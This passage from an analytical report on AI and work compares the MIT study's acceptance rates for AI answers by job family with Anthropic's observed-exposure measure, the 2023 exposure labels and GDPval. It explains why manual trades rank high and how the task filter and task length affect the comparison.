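The 23% does not carry over to language models, as Saccocio and Thompson accept. A firm can start using a general-purpose model without building anything. But they point out that the best models in the MIT study produced usable work about two thirds of the time, so a firm has to find out which third is bad and pay someone to fix it. Their argument amounts to OpenAI's calculation of the time saved on GDPval tasks, but in money and with setup costs added:

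saving per task = p × H − R − M − F / N

H, R and M are now the costs of the person's work, the review and the model, and p is the chance that the AI's work is usable. The firm spreads the setup cost, F, over N tasks.

Suppose a task costs $40 in wages, and using AI for it costs $1 for the model and $10 for review. If two thirds of the work is usable, the firm saves about $15.67 each time before setup costs, so it would need about 320 tasks to recover a setup cost of $5,000. That would take under seven working days for a firm that does the task 50 times a day, and about six years for one that does it once a week.

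These numbers are invented, but they show that cost and ability overlap as explanations, because a better model leaves less work to redo and so makes AI cheaper. If the usable share rose from two thirds to 95%, the saving before setup would rise to $27 and the firm would need only 185 tasks to break even. The model's fee hardly matters here because review costs ten times as much. A higher benchmark score reduces the cost of review only if the firm trusts the model enough to check less.

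Data from OpenAI's customers partly support the argument about fixed costs. OpenAI found that US public companies with its business products had more assets, more employees and higher research spending than those without. Larger companies can spread setup costs over more work, although they also differ in many other ways. Interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reported in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), also partly support the argument. People said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI, which costs far more than a subscription.

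In June, the 10% of OpenAI's business customers that used AI most intensively generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI found this gap among companies of all sizes and in many industries, so company size cannot fully explain it. These firms could all buy the same models, so neither benchmark scores nor token prices explain the gap. The top 10% were more likely to have connected AI to their own data and tools, and to have written reusable instructions for it. Those connections may have made AI more useful to them, or firms with more suitable work may have had better reason to build them.

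## Which occupations each measure ranks highest

The measures also disagree about which occupations AI is closest to taking on. In Anthropic's records of Claude use, programmers score highest and motorcycle mechanics are among the occupations that score zero. The order in the MIT study is nearly the opposite. Workers accepted 69.0% of AI answers in Installation, Maintenance and Repair, the job family that includes motorcycle mechanics, but only 55.6% in Computer and Mathematical occupations.

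### Acceptance rates in the MIT study

Of the 22 job families that Mertens and colleagues report, repair has the highest acceptance rate and legal has the lowest, at 49.8%. The next six after repair are construction, healthcare support, farming, production, cleaning and grounds maintenance, and transportation, where most of the work is physical. The seven lowest are mostly desk work: legal, science, engineering, computing, business and finance, management, and the arts.

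Some of these rates depend on few people. Each sitting produced five scores, so the 600 scores for Legal come from about 120 sittings, the 920 for repair from 184, the 665 for construction from 133, and the 175 for farming from 35. If the five scores from one sitting carried no more information than a single score, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points for Legal and seven for repair. Those margins are small enough to rank repair above Legal, but not to rank Legal below science (54.8%) or engineering (55.1%).

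Combining job families removes most of the doubt that acceptance is higher in manual work than in professional work. Acceptance averaged 68% across the 4,650 scores in repair, construction, farming, production, cleaning and transportation, and 55% across the 25,265 scores in legal, science, engineering, computing, business and management. But the gap between the highest and lowest families has narrowed as the data have grown. In April, rates ranged from 47% in legal to 73% in repair.

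The duration slope is statistically different from zero in 11 families, and in all of them AI does worse on longer tasks. The slope is steepest in personal care (−0.39), architecture and engineering (−0.34), computing (−0.29) and management (−0.28). It is −0.24 in both science and community and social service, −0.18 in sales, the arts, and business and finance, −0.15 in education and −0.14 in office work. From a starting acceptance rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowers acceptance by about 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the family.

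In April, only about a quarter of families had a slope statistically different from zero. The steepest April slope, −0.93, was probably mostly due to chance, since no July slope is steeper than −0.39. Small families could also have real slopes that their few scores don't reveal. Legal's estimate is 0.07, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.46, so longer legal tasks may well be harder for AI. The slope of −0.06 for healthcare practitioners is better evidence of a nearly flat curve because it is based on 5,235 scores. Even the widest interval, for farming, excludes the −1.08 that the MIT team calculated from METR's data.

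### How Anthropic measures observed exposure

Computing tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, and management tasks 5%, according to Anthropic. Such shares are hard to set beside acceptance rates because they depend on how many people do a kind of work and how often they ask for help. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure", which estimates how much of an occupation's work people already use Claude for. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for each task, which amounts to:

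task score = U × F × a

U is 1 if the task appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the 2023 exposure labels rate the task as something an LLM could speed up, with or without added software, and 0 otherwise. The factor a ranges from 0.5, when people work through the task with Claude, to 1, when they automate it fully. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

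Suppose workers in an occupation spend 40% of their time on a task that people hand over to Claude entirely, 30% on one that people do with Claude's help, and 30% on one that rarely appears in the records. The occupation would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0, or 55%.

Computer programmers score 75%, customer service representatives 70% and data entry keyers 67%. About 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. The quarter of workers with the highest scores earned 47% more on average than those with scores of zero.

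A zero can occur even when many of the workers who do a task use Claude. The minimum of 100 observations is about 0.0025% of the traffic Anthropic examined, and a task that only a few thousand people do might never reach it.

### The measures side by side

*How AI will reshape work* (Yanatma, 2026) gives the exposure figures from Anthropic's chart for all 22 job families and the observed figures for several of them. Anthropic calculated exposure from the 2023 labels, weighting tasks by time and occupations by employment.

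| Job family | MIT acceptance rate | Exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 55.6% | 94.3% | 35.8% |
| Business and Financial Operations | 55.6% | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| Office and Administrative Support | 63.9% | 90.0% | 34.3% |
| Legal | 49.8% | 89.0% | 20.4% |
| Architecture and Engineering | 55.1% | 84.8% | About 4% |
| Sales and Related | 62.6% | 62.0% | 26.9% |
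| Installation, Maintenance and Repair | 69.0% | 18.4% | No figure given |
| Construction and Extraction | 68.4% | 16.9% | No figure given |

Anthropic's text gives observed exposure in computing as 33% instead of 35.8%, a difference too small to affect the comparison. The two manual families should have low observed exposure because tasks labeled infeasible in 2023 count as zero, however often people use Claude for them.

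Exposure and acceptance rank the 22 families in almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about −0.81 (−1 would be an exact reversal).

Exposure and use agree much better, at least about which tasks people use AI for. Anthropic found that 97% of Claude use was for tasks the 2023 labels rate as feasible, and 68% was for tasks rated as feasible with an LLM alone. GPT-4 had rated only about 14% of all O\*NET tasks as feasible with an LLM alone. These figures are a fairer test of the labels than observed exposure because they do not exclude infeasible tasks in advance. But a few programming tasks make up much of Claude's use, so they heavily affect the result.

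### Why manual trades have high acceptance rates

The acceptance rates compare a small and possibly easy part of a motorcycle mechanic's job with most of a programmer's, so the reversal does not mean that AI is better at repairing motorcycles than at programming. The MIT study's filter for text-based tasks leaves out the repairs and keeps work such as writing up a job or explaining a fault to a customer. It keeps much more of a programmer's work, including the hard parts.

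Standards may also differ between fields. A service manager may accept a plain note that covers the main points, while a partner in a law firm may reject a memo over one wrong citation. The study has no human answers for comparison, so a low score could reflect either a strict grader or a weak answer.

The desk assignments were also longer. Computing assignments would take a person 20.2 hours on average, and repair assignments 5.1 hours. With the study's overall duration slope of −0.27, making repair assignments as long as computing ones would lower their acceptance rate from 69.0% to about 65.5%, so length explains only about a quarter of the 13.4-point gap. The construction results also suggest that length explains little of the gap, since workers accepted 68.4% of the answers there even though assignments averaged 12.1 hours.

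The filter is probably the most important of these explanations, because the job families with the least text-based work have the highest acceptance rates. But Mertens and colleagues have not tested it against the others. They found that newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in most job families, so the ranking is unlikely to be specific to the older models in the sample.

### Correcting for the filter

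Multiplying the share of tasks that passed the filter by the acceptance rate gives a rough correction:

corrected rate = share of tasks that passed × acceptance rate

For an O\*NET task and one of the 41 models chosen at random, the chance that a worker would accept the answer is about 38% (0.626 × 0.60). This estimate counts every task that failed the filter as a failure for AI, and assumes that the tasks workers haven't graded yet resemble the ones they have.

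Mertens and colleagues publish the share that passed in each family only as a chart, but the exposure figures are a crude substitute. They give 0.943 × 0.556, or 52%, for computing and 0.184 × 0.690, or 13%, for repair. The same calculation gives 58% for office work, 44% for legal work and 39% for sales. Computing moves from near the bottom to near the top, and the manual trades fall to the bottom.

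The substitute excludes too many manual tasks. The MIT filter required a smaller time saving, so more repair tasks would pass it. But for repair to overtake computing, about 76% of repair tasks would have to pass, even if computing's share stayed at 94%. That is very unlikely, because the average for all occupations is 62.6%.

The 38% figure weights every task equally, regardless of how long workers spend on it. It also counts a whole task as done when AI may have done only the written part, such as a technician's report on a repair. It is therefore not the share of work that AI could take over.

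Other factors make the 38% figure too low. It includes results from many small and old models. The MIT equation predicts 71% acceptance for a frontier model from the third quarter of 2025 on a 90-minute task, which would raise the corrected rate to about 44%. The models also had no files or software, and AI agents with both can do some of the tasks the filter excluded.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of tasks AI can do would not show how many jobs it could do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of radiology. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet demand for radiologists has risen, partly because the population is aging.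 Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, discuss results and sign the reports, so automating one of these tasks still leaves a person responsible for the rest.

### Why observed use is lower than exposure

According to Anthropic's figures, LLMs could speed up 94% of the work in computing, but observed exposure is only 33%. The corresponding figures are 90% and 34% in office work, and 85% and about 4% in architecture and engineering.

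Part of the gap comes from the formula, which gives as little as half credit to tasks that people do together with Claude. If people used Claude for every feasible computing task but always collaboratively, observed exposure would be only 47%. A score of 33% could mean that people regularly use Claude for anything from 33% of computing work, if they automate all of it, to 66%, if they automate none. Observed exposure can also rise when programmers move from Claude.ai to the API, where use is more often automated, even if they bring Claude the same tasks. Since August 2025, computing's share of Claude.ai use has fallen by 18% and its share of API use has risen by 14%.

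Anthropic suggests that the rest of the gap reflects the limits of the models and obstacles to using them, such as laws, the need for particular software, and the time it takes to check results. Its example is authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. Under the 2023 labels, an LLM alone could speed up this task, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for it. A clinic would need a system connected to its patient records and someone with the authority to approve each refill.

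People may also be using other products, such as specialized legal software, which Anthropic's records do not include.

The exposure labels may instead be too high. Mouchel and colleagues suspect that the 2023 labels' score of 48% is too high for general pediatricians, whose work consists largely of examining children. If they are right, some of the apparently unused potential doesn't exist, and adoption will never close the gap.

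Architecture and engineering helps to weigh these explanations. Workers there accepted 55.1% of AI answers, almost the same share as in computing, and exposure is nearly as high, but observed exposure is about a ninth of computing's. The quality of written answers therefore cannot explain why engineers use Claude so much less than programmers do. Engineers may use it less because their work requires drawings and design software, which the MIT study excluded, or because Claude is particularly popular among programmers. Records from companies that make engineering software would help to separate these two explanations.

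### What GDPval adds

GDPval, in which experts compare AI work with a professional's, supports the high ranking of software work. Transformer reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both usually beat the professionals at software development. Claude also matched or outperformed professionals on much of the work of editors. Editors belong to the arts and media family, another family with a below-average acceptance rate in the MIT study (57.4%). Models seemed weaker in occupations that involve building relationships or working out what a client really wants.

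These results can be consistent with the MIT study's. A program that needs edits would fail in the MIT study but could still beat a professional's program that needs even more. GDPval compares a model's work with that of a professional in the same field, so a field with strict standards does not automatically produce a low score. GDPval also gave models tools for running code, which help with programming more than with most other work.

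GDPval provides much less evidence on the other half of the reversal because it covers only occupations that are mainly digital, which excludes repairers and construction workers. Its results for single occupations are also imprecise. Each occupation has only five released tasks, so one unusual task can move a model's score by up to 20 percentage points.

Patwardhan and colleagues found the strongest models close to parity with professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. These results are hard to match with job families because a sector includes several of them. Real estate, for instance, includes concierges, sales agents and community association managers, whom O\*NET puts in three separate families.

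### Comparisons that are still missing

Researchers have compared exposure with use more often than they have compared either with graded output. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found that exposure exceeds Claude use in every major occupational group, which agrees with Anthropic's results. It also found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between scores on its tests for individual occupations and GDPval scores. This correlation appears to concern the ranking of models rather than occupations, because the paper compares it with how well general AI benchmarks predict GDPval scores, and those benchmarks give each model the same score for every occupation.

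Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence when they share a source. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* makes this point about its two exposure measures, which both rely on O\*NET. Every column in the table above also relies on O\*NET, so if it describes an occupation badly, all three figures could be misleading.

No published study appears to compare the MIT acceptance rates with observed exposure, by job family or by task, or to have had experts grade the same occupations' work by both the MIT and the GDPval standards. Grading by both standards would show how much of computing's low acceptance rate comes from strict graders. The comparison with observed exposure would be fairly easy, since the MIT team and Anthropic both label their data with O\*NET tasks. Matching Anthropic's records to the 6,648 tasks that workers have graded would show whether people use AI more for the tasks it does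 well, or mainly for the tasks that are easiest to hand over.
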